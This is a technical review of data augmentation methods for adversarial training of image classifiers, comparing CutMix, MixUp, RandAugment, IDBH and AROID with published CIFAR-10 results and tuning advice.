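The mask $M$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of the mask. The labels $y_A$ and $y_B$ are vectors with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The three methods differ only in the mask.

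*mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) introduced MixUp, in which the mask has the same value $\lambda$ everywhere and the result looks like a double exposure. $\lambda$ comes from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and the weaker image contributes 25 percent on average. With $\alpha = 0.2$, most values lie close to 0 or 1, and the weaker image contributes 10 percent on average and less than 5 percent in more than half of cases.

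In CutMix the mask is 0 inside a rectangle and 1 outside it, so a patch of one image replaces the same region of the other. The procedure of Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, is as follows:

1. Shuffle a copy of the batch, so that every image has a partner.
2. Draw $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and make each side of the window $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times the corresponding side of the image.
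3. Draw the window's centre uniformly within the image, and clip off whatever falls outside the border.
4. Copy the partner's pixels into the window.
5. Recompute $\lambda$ from the area actually replaced, and mix the two labels in that ratio.

Suppose a 20 by 20 pixel window lies completely inside a 32 by 32 picture of a dog and is filled with part of a picture of a cat. The window covers 400 of the 1,024 pixels, or 39 percent, so the label becomes 61 percent dog and 39 percent cat. The cross-entropy loss is 0.61 times the loss for "dog" plus 0.39 times the loss for "cat".

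Step 5 is easy to leave out and affects most images. A 20-pixel window fits inside the image only about 14 percent of the time. If its centre is in a corner, it replaces roughly 100 pixels, so the correct label is 90 percent dog. Averaged over all positions, the window replaces 28 percent of the image, but code without step 5 would always label the result 39 percent cat.

*Data Augmentation using Random Image Cropping and Patching for Deep CNNs* (Takahashi, Matsubara and Uehara, 2018) describes RICAP, short for random image cropping and patching. RICAP picks a random point that divides the new image into four rectangles, fills each with a crop from a different image, and weights the four labels by area. If the point in a 32×32 image lies 20 pixels from the left and 12 from the top, the rectangles contain 240, 144, 400 and 240 pixels, so the largest label share is 39 percent. The crops can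 come from any part of their source images, whereas a CutMix patch keeps the position it had in its source image.

*SmoothMix* (Lee, Zaheer and colleagues, 2020) softens the edge of the patch out of concern that a network could learn to notice the sharp border instead of the object. The mask is either a square with faded borders or a round Gaussian spot that is strongest at its centre. The labels are again mixed according to the mask's average value. A Gaussian spot with a standard deviation of 8 pixels, centred in a 32 by 32 image, averages about 0.36, so the image that shows through the spot gets 36 percent of the label.

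As with any augmentation, the attack comes after mixing and perturbs the mixed image. Rebuffi and colleagues tried both orders and found that augmenting before the attack was significantly better. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) also reports that augmenting clean images with MixUp, CutMix or Cutout gave more robustness than augmenting attacked ones, but somewhat lower clean accuracy. With TRADES, the clean loss uses the mixed label instead of the ordinary one.

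### The comparison of augmentations

Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs, in batches of 512 images. The learning rate dropped tenfold two-thirds of the way through, and the training attack used 10 steps. For each setting, they kept the better of two early-stopped networks and measured its robust accuracy at 8/255 with their usual combination of APGD and MultiTargeted. The table gives their published results with weight averaging.

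| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain over pad-and-crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 84.32% | 54.44% | |
| MixUp | | 55.35% | +0.91 |
| RandAugment | 86.65% | 55.46% | +1.02 |
| AutoAugment | 86.51% | 55.68% | +1.24 |
| RandAugment without Invert, Posterize and Solarize | 86.30% | 56.51% | +2.07 |
| CutMix | 86.22% | 57.50% | +3.06 |
| CutMix with the reduced RandAugment | | 58.09% | +3.65 |

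The MixUp figure is calculated from the gain stated in the main text, but the appendix gives 55.62 percent. RICAP, SmoothMix and Cutout appear only as points in a chart, where they cluster with CutMix above MixUp. These four patching methods raised clean accuracy by an average of 1.54 points over pad-and-crop.

The 3.06-point gain from CutMix is too large to be noise. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, trained ten networks with pad-and-crop and ten with CutMix, and the spread was 0.39 points for pad-and-crop and 0.24 for CutMix. MixUp, RandAugment and AutoAugment are too close to rank. The extra 0.59 points from adding the reduced RandAugment to CutMix are also uncertain, since that result is the best of a search over twelve settings.

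AutoAugment and RandAugment did worse in the earlier version, both ending below the pad-and-crop baseline. For the final version, the researchers tuned the number and strength of RandAugment's operations under adversarial training. They also used an implementation that avoids a quirk of the original code, in which a low overall strength can produce a drastic Posterize. These changes may explain why RandAugment improved. The AutoAugment policy still came from ordinary training, so its move from below the baseline to 1.24 points above it is a reason not to rely on any single AutoAugment result.

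Without weight averaging, CutMix loses its advantage. Under a 40-step PGD attack, the best CutMix and Cutout checkpoints performed about as well as pad-and-crop, and the best MixUp checkpoint did significantly worse. CutMix may compare less well under stronger attacks. Rebuffi and colleagues report that averaging the predictions of two CutMix networks gave 56.35 percent robust accuracy, 3.82 points more than one network alone. That implies 52.53 percent for a single CutMix network without weight averaging, about a point below pad-and-crop's 53.66 percent.

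Averaging the weights helped some augmentations much more than others. It raised robust accuracy by 0.78 points with pad-and-crop. In the earlier version, the gains were 2.05 points with Cutout, 3.14 with CutMix using a fixed window, and up to 5.79 with MixUp. The gains are largest where robust accuracy stays level late in training, because the average then combines networks that are all still robust. Robust overfitting still occurs with Cutout but not with CutMix.

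CutMix can fail to improve peak robustness when tested without weight averaging, as it did in the early experiments of Rice and colleagues, so that result alone is not a good reason to drop it.

### How much to cut or blend

Rebuffi and colleagues also varied the strength of three methods. Cutout and CutMix each reached their highest robust accuracy with a window length of 20 pixels, which removes a large part of the image. MixUp did best at $\alpha = 0.2$, where most of the blended images are almost identical to one of the originals, and got steadily worse as $\alpha$ increased.

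The best window length is less certain than that contrast. The earlier version found that the best Cutout length was 18 pixels, and that the best CutMix length depended on whether training used weight averaging. For ordinary training on CIFAR-10, DeVries and Taylor selected a similar Cutout length of 16 pixels. They found that accuracy rose with square size up to that length and then fell, eventually below that of a network trained without Cutout. A reasonable search for adversarial training would cover 16, 18 and 20 pixels.

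The network behind the headline CutMix result of 57.50 percent used windows of random size rather than a fixed 20-pixel window, with the area drawn uniformly as in step 2 above. After clipping, random windows replace about 32 percent of the image on average, compared with 28 percent for the fixed window. These averages are similar, but the random windows range from small patches to very large ones.

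For MixUp, Rice and colleagues recommended $\alpha = 1.4$, seven times the value that Rebuffi and colleagues prefer. At 1.4, the image with less weight contributes 28 percent of the blend on average. The two groups probably disagree because they were solving different problems. Strong blending makes the training images hard to memorise, so it limits robust overfitting and performs well at the end of a long training run. But it also stops the network from fitting the data well. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained without averaging, values of $\alpha$ near zero led to overfitting and large ones to underfitting. Early stopping and averaged weights leave less overfitting to prevent, so the harm strong blending does to the fit outweighs its benefit.

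In ordinary training on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that MixUp helped with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4 and that large values caused underfitting, but on CIFAR-10 they got good results with $\alpha = 1$. A MixUp setting copied from ordinary CIFAR-10 training is therefore likely to be too strong for adversarial training.

### Colour operations that lower robustness

RandAugment applies a few randomly chosen operations from a fixed list, with one setting for the number of operations and another for their strength. To find which operations were harmful, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a separate WRN-28-10 for each, using only that operation in RandAugment. They did this at strengths 3 and 5 and compared each network's robust accuracy on held-out images with the median for all fifteen operations, which was 53.61 percent at strength 3 and 53.81 percent at strength 5.

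| Operation | What it does | Difference from median, strength 3 | Difference from median, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | turns the image into its negative | −6.84 | −5.18 |
| Posterize | keeps fewer levels per colour channel | −0.59 | −4.20 |
| Solarize | inverts only the bright values | −2.15 | +0.49 |
| Contrast | changes the contrast | +1.17 | +0.20 |
| Brightness | changes the brightness | +0.98 | +0.59 |
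| Color | changes the saturation | +0.39 | +0.68 |
| Equalize | evens out the histogram | +0.78 | +0.59 |

The remaining operations, which include rotation, shearing, shifting and sharpening, all stayed within 0.8 points of the median.

The held-out set had 1,024 images, so each image accounts for about 0.1 points. The effect of Invert amounts to 53 to 70 images, which is hard to attribute to chance. The effect of Posterize at strength 5 is also convincing, at 43 images. The effect of Solarize is doubtful, since it lowered accuracy by 22 images at strength 3 but raised it by 5 at strength 5. The small gains for contrast and brightness can't show that these operations help, but they make serious harm unlikely at these strengths.

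When Rebuffi and colleagues removed Invert, Posterize and Solarize from the list and repeated the search, the best robust accuracy rose from 55.46 to 56.51 percent. Because they removed all three together, we can't tell how much of the 1.05-point gain came from removing each one. Removing all three is the sensible default, since it has no downside. Ready-made augmentation policies are worth checking for these operations, because they were usually tuned for clean accuracy.

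### The low-level-feature hypothesis

Rebuffi and colleagues hypothesize that this ranking arises because augmentations for adversarial training need to preserve low-level features, meaning local patterns such as edges and small textures. MixUp overlays the edges of two images everywhere, while patching changes local patterns only along the border of the patch. Takahashi and colleagues had drawn the same distinction for ordinary training, arguing that blending creates local features absent from the original dataset, and that these can disturb training like an excessive adversarial perturbation.

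Blending might be especially harmful under attack because it shrinks the differences between pixels that an attacker has to overcome. Suppose two neighbouring pixels differ by 20 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. An attacker with a budget of 8 can darken the brighter pixel and brighten the darker one, but the first pixel will still be brighter by 4. If MixUp gives this image a weight of 0.6, the difference shrinks to 12 before the attack, and the attacker can reverse it to −4. A budget of 8 does as much damage to the faded image as a budget of about 13 would do to the original. CutMix either keeps the full difference of 20 or removes the edge completely. This calculation ignores what the second image adds at the same place, but it is consistent with the finding that MixUp leads to underfitting as blending increases.

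The two sweeps are the best evidence for the hypothesis. Large CutMix windows do best even though they take the image far from the original, so distance from the original is not what matters. Posterize also fits the hypothesis, because it merges similar pixel values and so erases faint edges and gradual shading.

Invert, the most harmful operation in the test, is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It turns an image into a negative, which swaps light and dark and changes the colours but keeps every edge in the same place and at the same strength. The hypothesis can explain the harm only if "preserving low-level features" includes preserving their colour and the direction of their contrast. A simpler explanation is that negatives look nothing like the test images, so a network trained on many of them uses capacity on a task that isn't in the test.

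The result for Posterize has another possible explanation. With 4 bits per channel, the remaining levels are 16 steps apart, so rounding to the nearest level removes any perturbation smaller than 8 steps. A network could learn to do this rounding on posterized training images, but it wouldn't help on ordinary test images, whose values can lie anywhere. The experiments don't distinguish this conjecture from a loss of features.

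The hypothesis doesn't explain the differences among patching methods either. Cutout preserves the visible part of the image just as well as CutMix but overfits more and gains less. The earlier version offers diversity as a reason. Rebuffi and colleagues generated 10,000 images with each method and used a measure of perceptual similarity to find each image's nearest neighbour among the training set, the test set and the other generated images. The nearest neighbour was a training image for 96 percent of MixUp images, 94 percent of Cutout images and 84 percent of CutMix images, so CutMix produces images that differ more from the training set. But diversity can't be the whole explanation, since MixUp and Cutout are nearly equal on this measure and Cutout gives more robustness. The two ideas explain the results better together, which suggests that an augmentation should produce varied images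 without damaging their local detail.

Other research contradicts any general rule against colour changes. Tack and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with single augmentations and with pairs of them. They found that colour jitter, a random change of brightness, contrast and saturation, was "crucial" alongside Cutout, and suggested that this was because it made the images more diverse. They measured robustness with only 10 steps of PGD, which is weak evidence for a gain, but the single-operation tests by Rebuffi and colleagues also support mild colour changes. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) also reports good robustness with IDBH, an augmentation scheme that includes colour operations.

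Evidence that patching works better than blending is mixed. In the Fourier study *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, MixUp and CutMix performed about equally and Cutout did poorly. The study found that robust networks rely mainly on low-frequency information, the gradual variation across an image, and attributed Cutout's poor performance to the fact that it loses some of this information. This explanation differs from one based on edges and textures, and it leads to a different ranking.

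*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that adding CutMix or MixUp to adversarial training with no other changes considerably lowered performance. AutoAugment, colour jitter and Cutout all gave good gains when used with the paper's proposed method. CutMix improved once the researchers adopted several training techniques from other work. The training procedure can therefore change how augmentations rank, and part of the gap between CutMix and MixUp in any one comparison may come from how well the procedure suits each.

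None of these papers directly measures how much low-level information an augmentation preserves and then relates that to robustness. The hypothesis is useful for screening out image negatives, coarse reductions in colour levels and heavy blending, but it can't predict which of two mild augmentations will work better.

### What to try first

For a first attempt on CIFAR-10 with a network of about the size of WRN-28-10 and no extra training images, the evidence supports this order:

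1. CutMix after pad-and-crop, with weight averaging, random window sizes and recomputed labels. It has the largest gain and the only one with a published spread over ten runs. Smaller networks gain less.
2. CutMix together with RandAugment, leaving out Invert, Posterize and Solarize. This is worth testing once CutMix alone has beaten the baseline, because the additional gain is small and needs a search over the number and strength of the operations.
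3. Cutout with a window of 16 to 20 pixels. It suits code that can't handle mixed labels, and it also benefits from weight averaging.
4. MixUp at $\alpha = 0.2$, if patching makes no sense for the data. Images that contain several objects are one such case, because a patch can cover the very object that the label names.

RICAP and SmoothMix are reasonable substitutes for CutMix, but nothing in the comparison gives a reason to prefer them.

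If weight averaging isn't possible, pad-and-crop with early stopping is the safer choice for peak robustness. The ranking is also much less useful when the training set includes many generated images. In that setting, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) found that Cutout, CutMix, AutoAugment and IDBH were less effective and gave robust accuracies within half a point of one another, so pad-and-crop is again the transformation to try first.

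## Setting the strength and variety of augmentation to fit the model

The right strength for an augmentation depends on how much the network can learn. When Li and Spratling tuned Cutout, the best square was 20 by 20 pixels for a PreAct ResNet-18 but 8 by 8 for a much smaller network. More variety nearly always helped in their tests. They therefore recommend making augmentation as diverse as possible and tuning its strength separately for each network.

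### Measuring hardness

Degrees of rotation and pixels of Cutout have no common scale, so Li and Spratling define one. They adversarially train a reference network without any augmentation, then compare its robust accuracy on the original test images with its robust accuracy on augmented ones:

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy on original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on augmented test images}}$$

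The reference network had 46.93 percent robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. When the test images were rotated by 12 degrees, its accuracy under the same attack fell to about 35 percent, so the rotation's hardness is 46.93/35 ≈ 1.34. An augmentation with a hardness of 1 leaves robust accuracy unchanged, and one with a hardness of 2 halves it.

Hardness is based on affinity, a measure that *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Smullin and colleagues, 2021) proposed for ordinary training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) defines affinity as a network's accuracy on augmented images divided by its accuracy on the originals. Hardness inverts this ratio and uses robust accuracy instead of clean accuracy.

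With the formula, Li and Spratling could set very different transformations to the same hardness. The table gives some of their settings for CIFAR-10.

| | Hardness 1.04 | Hardness 1.34 | Hardness 1.87 | Hardness 3.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of the reference network | 45% | 35% | 25% | 15% |
| Rotation | 3° | 12° | 19° | 31° |
| Horizontal shift | 1 pixel | 4 pixels | 7 pixels | 11 pixels |
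| Brightness, as a share of the original | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Side of a Cutout square inside the image | 3 pixels | 9 pixels | 13 pixels | 18 pixels |

The robust accuracies are nominal values that each setting only approximates. They are also for one reference network, so another architecture needs its own table. Surprisingly, a network trained without shifted images loses about a quarter of its robust accuracy when images are shifted by 4 pixels, the largest shift that pad-and-crop makes in either direction.

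### The three phases

To study hardness by itself, Li and Spratling trained a WRN-34-1, a network with only about half a million weights, on one transformation at a time. They tested twelve transformations, most of them at seven levels of hardness, and averaged the results over five runs. Each training image had a 50 percent chance of being augmented. They fixed the position of the Cutout square at the start of training so that it would not add variety.

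A second experiment applied combinations of augmentations, of increasing hardness, to every image. The mildest combined flips with pad-and-crop. The hardest added a 16 by 16 Cutout square and TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen transformation at a random strength.

Robust overfitting, measured as the drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the end of training, generally shrank as hardness increased. Clean and robust accuracy went through roughly three phases:

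1. Both rise. The network has capacity to spare and benefits from the more complex data. Only some transformations showed this phase, and only at the mildest levels.
2. Clean accuracy falls while robust accuracy keeps rising. The network can no longer fit the augmented images as well, but what it learns about resisting the attack carries over better to new images.
3. Both fall. This happened with the hardest combinations.

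The combinations also differ in diversity, which makes the second experiment less controlled than the first. But diversity raised both kinds of accuracy when Li and Spratling tested it separately, so it can't explain why both fell.

### Why less overfitting can mean a worse model

The third phase is underfitting: the network is too small to learn the training task well in the first place. Adversarial training already requires it to label images correctly and to keep its output stable around each of them. Heavy augmentation adds a wide range of distorted images to the same job. Once capacity runs out, clean accuracy suffers, and this limits robust accuracy as well, because an image that the network mislabels before the attack can't count as robust. Robust accuracy is therefore a product:

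robust accuracy = clean accuracy × share of correctly labelled images that survive the attack.

With WRN-34-1, TrivialAugment moved the two factors in opposite directions. At the end of training, the baseline had 78.96 percent clean accuracy and 43.84 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so 55.5 percent of the images it labelled correctly were still labelled correctly under attack. TrivialAugment raised that share to 57.1 percent, which would have increased robust accuracy to 45.1 percent if clean accuracy had stayed the same. But clean accuracy fell to 73.37 percent, and robust accuracy was 41.92 percent, almost two points below the baseline.

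Overfitting is usually measured as the drop in robust accuracy between the best checkpoint and the end of training. The drop was only 0.1 points with TrivialAugment, compared with 1.3 points for the baseline, but a drop can also be small because both accuracies are low. A network that assigns every CIFAR-10 image to the same class has 10 percent robust accuracy throughout training and doesn't overfit. The drop is useful for diagnosing a setting, but choosing the setting with the smallest drop leads to the third phase.

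### Where the hardness measure fails

Horizontal shifts, vertical shifts and changes in colour saturation did not follow the pattern. Milder settings helped, but at a hardness of 1.34, training with any of them gave about the same overfitting and final robust accuracy as training without augmentation.

For saturation, this setting turns colourful pictures almost grey, and Li and Spratling suggest that the loss of diversity is the cause. For shifts, they point out that the object is usually in the middle of a CIFAR-10 image. A shift cuts off background and leaves a black bar on one side, and a larger shift mainly makes the bar wider. A wider bar lowers the robust accuracy of a network that has never seen one, but it may give a network in training little new to learn.

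Hardness measures how much a transformation harms a network that hasn't trained on it, but tuning depends on how difficult the transformed images are to learn. Transformations that do more harm usually produce images that are harder to learn. Li and Spratling regard the exceptions as a defect in their measure, so a hardness value is better for choosing which settings to try than for picking the final one.

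### Three kinds of diversity

Diversity can come from a transformation's type, location or strength. Li and Spratling varied each of these while keeping the average hardness roughly constant.

To vary the type of augmentation, they built pools of up to ten transformations of about the same hardness and augmented each image with one drawn at random. Larger pools reduced robust overfitting and raised both robust and clean accuracy. The effect was stronger with harder transformations.

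To test the effect of varying position, they compared Cutout at a fixed position with Cutout at random positions. A 4 by 4 square fits inside a 32 by 32 image in 841 positions, all with the same strength, whereas a rotation by a given angle has only two versions, clockwise and anticlockwise. Random positions greatly reduced overfitting and raised both accuracies at almost every level of hardness. Cropshift, the cropping method described below, gave the same result.

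Varying the strength had a less consistent effect. Li and Spratling compared training at the middle of seven hardness levels with training on ranges around it, up to all seven. The wider ranges clearly improved robustness for rotation and for the fixed-position versions of Cutout and Cropshift, but had no significant effect on robustness for the other transformations. Clean accuracy rose for almost all of them.

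All of these gains were measured at the end of training. Early stopping could recover some of the robustness without any added diversity, so the experiments are better evidence of how the three kinds of diversity rank than of how much they would improve the best checkpoint.

### Cropshift step by step

Pad-and-crop offers little variety in crop position. With 4 pixels of padding, it can produce only 9 × 9 = 81 different crops, and it fills in black on the opposite side for whatever it cuts from one side. Its strength also varies without control, since some crops remove four rows and four columns of the image and others remove nothing.

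Cropshift, which Li and Spratling designed as a replacement, cuts out a region and then places it independently. Its strength $N$ is the total number of rows and columns it removes. For a 32 by 32 image and $N = 8$, one run could go as follows:

1. Divide the 8 lines at random between columns and rows, for example 3 columns and 5 rows. The region to keep is then 29 pixels wide and 27 high.
2. Choose at random where the region lies in the original. Here, the cut removes 1 column on the left, 2 on the right, 2 rows at the top and 3 at the bottom.
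3. Start with a black 32 by 32 image.
4. Choose a new random position for the region and paste it there. With no offset to the right and 4 pixels down, black covers 3 columns on the right, 4 rows at the top and 1 at the bottom.

The resulting image keeps 783 of the original 1,024 pixels. At this strength alone, Cropshift can turn a single image into more than 3,000 different ones, because it chooses what to cut separately from where to put the rest.

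Code copied literally from the published pseudocode can fail because it draws each offset from the integers below the number of removed lines. If step 1 assigns no lines to the columns, that range is empty. The region can also never touch the right or bottom edge. Allowing offsets from zero up to and including the number of removed lines fixes both problems.

### The four layers of IDBH

Li and Spratling built their full scheme, Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness (IDBH), around Cropshift. Each image passes through four layers in order, and each layer has its own probability of acting:

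1. Flip mirrors half of the images.
2. Crop applies Cropshift with a strength drawn at random from a range.
3. Colour and shape picks one transformation from a list and then a strength from that transformation's range. The list has saturation, brightness, contrast, automatic contrast, sharpness, histogram equalization, horizontal and vertical shear, and rotation.
4. Dropout applies Random Erasing, which resembles Cutout but also varies the area and proportions of the rectangle.

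The list leaves out Invert, Posterize and Solarize, the three operations that Rebuffi and colleagues removed from RandAugment.

Li and Spratling tuned all the layers together because the layers affect diversity differently. A stronger Cropshift makes the images both harder and more varied, while stronger colour and shape changes make them harder but hardly more varied. They therefore kept the third layer, which changes colour and shape, fairly weak and left room to adjust the others.

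The search covered eight strength ranges for Cropshift, from 1–5 up to 1–12, five settings for Random Erasing, including no erasing, and two versions of the third layer. One version chooses colour changes 75 percent of the time and rotates by at most 10 degrees. The other chooses shape changes 60 percent of the time and rotates by up to 30 degrees. Each of the 80 combinations requires a complete adversarial training run to test.

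For CIFAR-10, both networks did best with the version that favours colour, but they needed different amounts of cropping and erasing:

| Network | Cropshift strength | Random Erasing |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | 1 to 5 | none |
| PreAct ResNet-18, weak variant | 1 to 10 | half of the images, 2 to 33% of the area |
| PreAct ResNet-18, strong variant | 1 to 10 | every image, 2 to 33% of the area |

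They kept two variants for the PreAct ResNet-18 because the strong one is less suited to weight averaging. They describe no separate validation set for the search, so the chosen settings may fit the test images slightly too well.

### Results on a small and a larger network

The next table compares the augmentations under AutoAttack, without weight averaging. Each value is an average over three runs. Li and Spratling tuned Cutout and CutMix separately for each network.

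| Network | Augmentation | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | flips and pad-and-crop | 78.37% | 45.11% | 43.84% |
| WRN-34-1 | Cutout, 8 by 8 | 77.65% | 45.22% | 44.43% |
| WRN-34-1 | CutMix | 74.12% | 45.10% | 44.49% |
| WRN-34-1 | TrivialAugment | 73.19% | 42.06% | 41.92% |
| WRN-34-1 | IDBH | 79.07% | 46.15% | 45.65% |
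| PreAct ResNet-18 | flips and pad-and-crop | 82.50% | 48.21% | 42.46% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Cutout, 20 by 20 | 83.35% | 49.18% | 47.75% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | CutMix | 82.47% | 49.73% | 48.09% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | TrivialAugment | 81.68% | 48.83% | 48.62% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | IDBH, weak | 84.98% | 50.34% | 48.94% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | IDBH, strong | 83.96% | 50.74% | 49.99% |

At the best checkpoints, IDBH improved robust accuracy over the baseline by 1.0 point on the small network and 2.5 points on the larger one, and it also raised clean accuracy. On both networks, IDBH at the end of training also beat the early-stopped baseline. The standard deviation of robust accuracy between runs was below 0.6 points for the baseline on the larger network and much lower for most other results, so these gains are much larger than the variation between runs.

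Most of the gain comes from the other layers and the joint tuning rather than from Cropshift. When Li and Spratling replaced Cropshift with a retuned pad-and-crop in the strong variant, robust accuracy at the best checkpoint was still 50.15 percent. A practitioner who can't easily add Cropshift therefore loses about 0.6 points by using pad-and-crop instead.

On the PreAct ResNet-18, well-tuned Cutout and CutMix also beat the baseline's best checkpoint, by 1.0 and 1.5 points, without the weight averaging they needed in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments. The reason for this difference is unclear, because the two studies used different networks, training losses and schedules, and Li and Spratling trained the CutMix networks for longer. If weight averaging isn't possible, a tuned Cutout is therefore worth testing against pad-and-crop.

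TrivialAugment has no settings to tune, so it is a good test of how model capacity changes the effect of augmentation. It lowered the best robust accuracy of the WRN-34-1 by 3.1 points and raised that of the PreAct ResNet-18, which has over 11 million weights, by 0.6 points. In a later comparison, *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2024) reports a gain of 1.6 points on a WRN-34-10, which has 46 million weights. AutoAugment's effect also improved with model size, with changes of −2.5, +0.9 and +2.3 points on the same three models.

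This trend is convincing only between the smallest network and the other two. The earlier paper measured the WRN-34-10 baseline at 53.42 percent, rather than the later 52.26, and against that higher figure TrivialAugment gains only 0.4 points and AutoAugment 1.2.

The Cutout sizes support the same conclusion, since the best square for the PreAct ResNet-18 has about six times the area of the best one for the smaller WRN-34-1. Using either network's best size on the other would make Cutout look less useful than it is.

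### AROID: learning a policy during training

The main drawback of IDBH is how long its search takes. Li, Qiu and Spratling put it at 412.83 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor for the PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, or about 5.2 hours for each of the 80 runs. Their later method, AROID, learns the augmentation while the classifier trains and needs 9.51 hours for the same network.

A second network, the policy network, takes each training image and outputs four sets of probabilities, one each for flipping, cropping, colour or shape changes, and erasing. Each probability is for one option, which is either an operation at a specific strength or no change. The method draws one option from each set, applies the four in order and passes the result to ordinary adversarial training. The augmentation can therefore differ between images and change as training proceeds.

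Training the policy network needs a score for each augmentation. If $x$ is the original image and $\hat{x}$ the augmented one, the score is

$$\big[L(\hat{x}_{\text{adv}}) - L(\hat{x})\big] - \lambda\,\big[L_0(\hat{x}) - L_0(x)\big].$$

In the first bracket, $L$ is the loss of the classifier being trained, and $\hat{x}_{\text{adv}}$ is the augmented image after a short PGD attack. This bracket is large when the augmentation makes the image easy to attack. In the second bracket, $L_0$ is the loss of a fixed network trained on clean images without augmentation, so the bracket is large when the image no longer looks like the original data. A larger weight $\lambda$ makes the augmentation milder.

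A separate penalty preserves diversity by discouraging very small and very large probabilities. With 16 cropping options, for example, it acts on any option whose probability is below 5.6 percent or above 25 percent. Without this penalty, the policy network settled on a few augmentations and robust accuracy fell from 50.57 to 22.47 percent. Removing the second bracket lowered robust accuracy by 1.2 points and clean accuracy by 2.7 points, which fits the earlier evidence on excessive hardness.

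Many image operations have no usable gradient, so the policy network learns by trial and error. Every five classifier updates, it draws eight augmentations for each image in a batch, scores them, and makes the choices with above-average scores more likely. Li and colleagues estimate that this adds at most 43.6 percent to the computation of ordinary adversarial training. Running time may increase more, since training took 9.51 hours, 84 percent longer than an average IDBH run. Drawing four augmentations every 20 updates instead reduced the time to 6.24 hours, with almost the same robust accuracy.

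On the PreAct ResNet-18, AROID reached 50.57 percent robust accuracy and IDBH 50.47 percent, so AROID's advantage there is the time it saves. On the WRN-34-10, AROID reached 55.91 percent and IDBH 55.29 percent, but IDBH used settings tuned for the smaller network. Having many augmentations to choose from is not enough by itself, since drawing uniformly from AROID's own list gave the PreAct ResNet-18 49.18 percent robust and 81.00 percent clean accuracy, 1.4 and 3.7 points less than the learned policy.

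The learned policies made augmentation harder as training went on. In the example Li and colleagues followed, AROID rarely erased large areas before epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped. Robust overfitting usually begins soon after that drop, so strong augmentation may be most useful from then on. The policies used histogram equalization and sharpness changes more than rotation, Solarize and Posterize. They differed clearly between images for erasing but only slightly for flips and crops, which may be why schemes that treat every image alike still do well.

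AROID still needs some tuning. The best $\lambda$ varies with the network and dataset, and testing each value takes a separate run. Testing five values with the lower-compute version would take about 31 hours, still far less than the IDBH search. Users can also save the policy network at every epoch and reuse the saved versions to train another classifier. A second WRN-34-10 trained this way reached 55.61 percent robust accuracy, with about as much compute as an ordinary augmentation needs.

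### How ordinary training differs

For ordinary training, some researchers recommend making augmentation both harder and more diverse. The clearest example is *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), which builds on an earlier method called AugMix. AugMix runs an image through several random chains of transformations and blends the results with random weights. AugMax instead searches for the blending weights that most increase the network's loss. On CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions, AugMax beat the previous best method by 3.03 points.

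Robustness to corruptions differs from adversarial robustness because the corruptions aren't chosen to fool a particular network. Adding AugMax to training without other changes improved only slightly on AugMix. Wang and colleagues had to design a new normalization layer to handle AugMax's more varied features, which they say may otherwise need a larger network.

Gontijo Lopes and colleagues found that affinity and diversity together predict how well an augmentation works. Li and Spratling also cite this work to support the view that more hardness helps, but that reading is doubtful because high affinity means low hardness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* likewise concludes from several empirical studies that models gain most when both affinity and diversity are high. Such varied but mild augmentation is close to what Li and Spratling themselves recommend.

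The best augmentation strength also depends on network size in ordinary training. *RandAugment* (2019) reports that the best strength on its scale was 4 and 5 for two Wide ResNets, but 9 and 7 for two other architectures with much longer training schedules. According to *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021), the RandAugment experiments showed that more complex networks and larger datasets need stronger augmentation. DeVries and Taylor found that Cutout squares that are too large lower accuracy in ordinary training too.

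The difference is therefore probably one of degree. Too much augmentation hurts both kinds of training, but adversarial training reaches the limit sooner because it uses more of the network's capacity. A strength tuned for clean accuracy is therefore a poor default for adversarial training, though it is a reasonable upper end for a search.

### Calibrating a new model

The following procedure needs far fewer runs than the 80 of the IDBH search. It uses the held-out images from the baseline comparison throughout.

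1. Adversarially train the network once without any augmentation, and measure the robust accuracy of its best checkpoint with 50-step PGD.
2. Apply each candidate transformation to the held-out images at several strengths and compute its hardness. Note the strengths that give about 1.04, 1.17 and 1.34. Drop or weaken any operation that is already very hard at its mildest setting.
3. Build a pipeline with plenty of variety: flips, Cropshift, a mild layer with many colour and shape operations, and random positions and sizes for erasing. Leave this list alone for the rest of the search.
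4. Change the strength through cropping and erasing only. For CIFAR-10, three reasonable starting points are Cropshift up to 5 without erasing, Cropshift up to 10 with erasing on half of the images, and the same with erasing on all of them.
5. Train each setting for the full schedule. Short runs end before robust overfitting sets in and so favour settings that are too weak.
6. Choose the setting with the highest robust accuracy at the best checkpoint. If a harder setting lowers both clean and robust accuracy, skip everything harder still.
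7. Repeat the winner and the baseline with three seeds and run AutoAttack on both.

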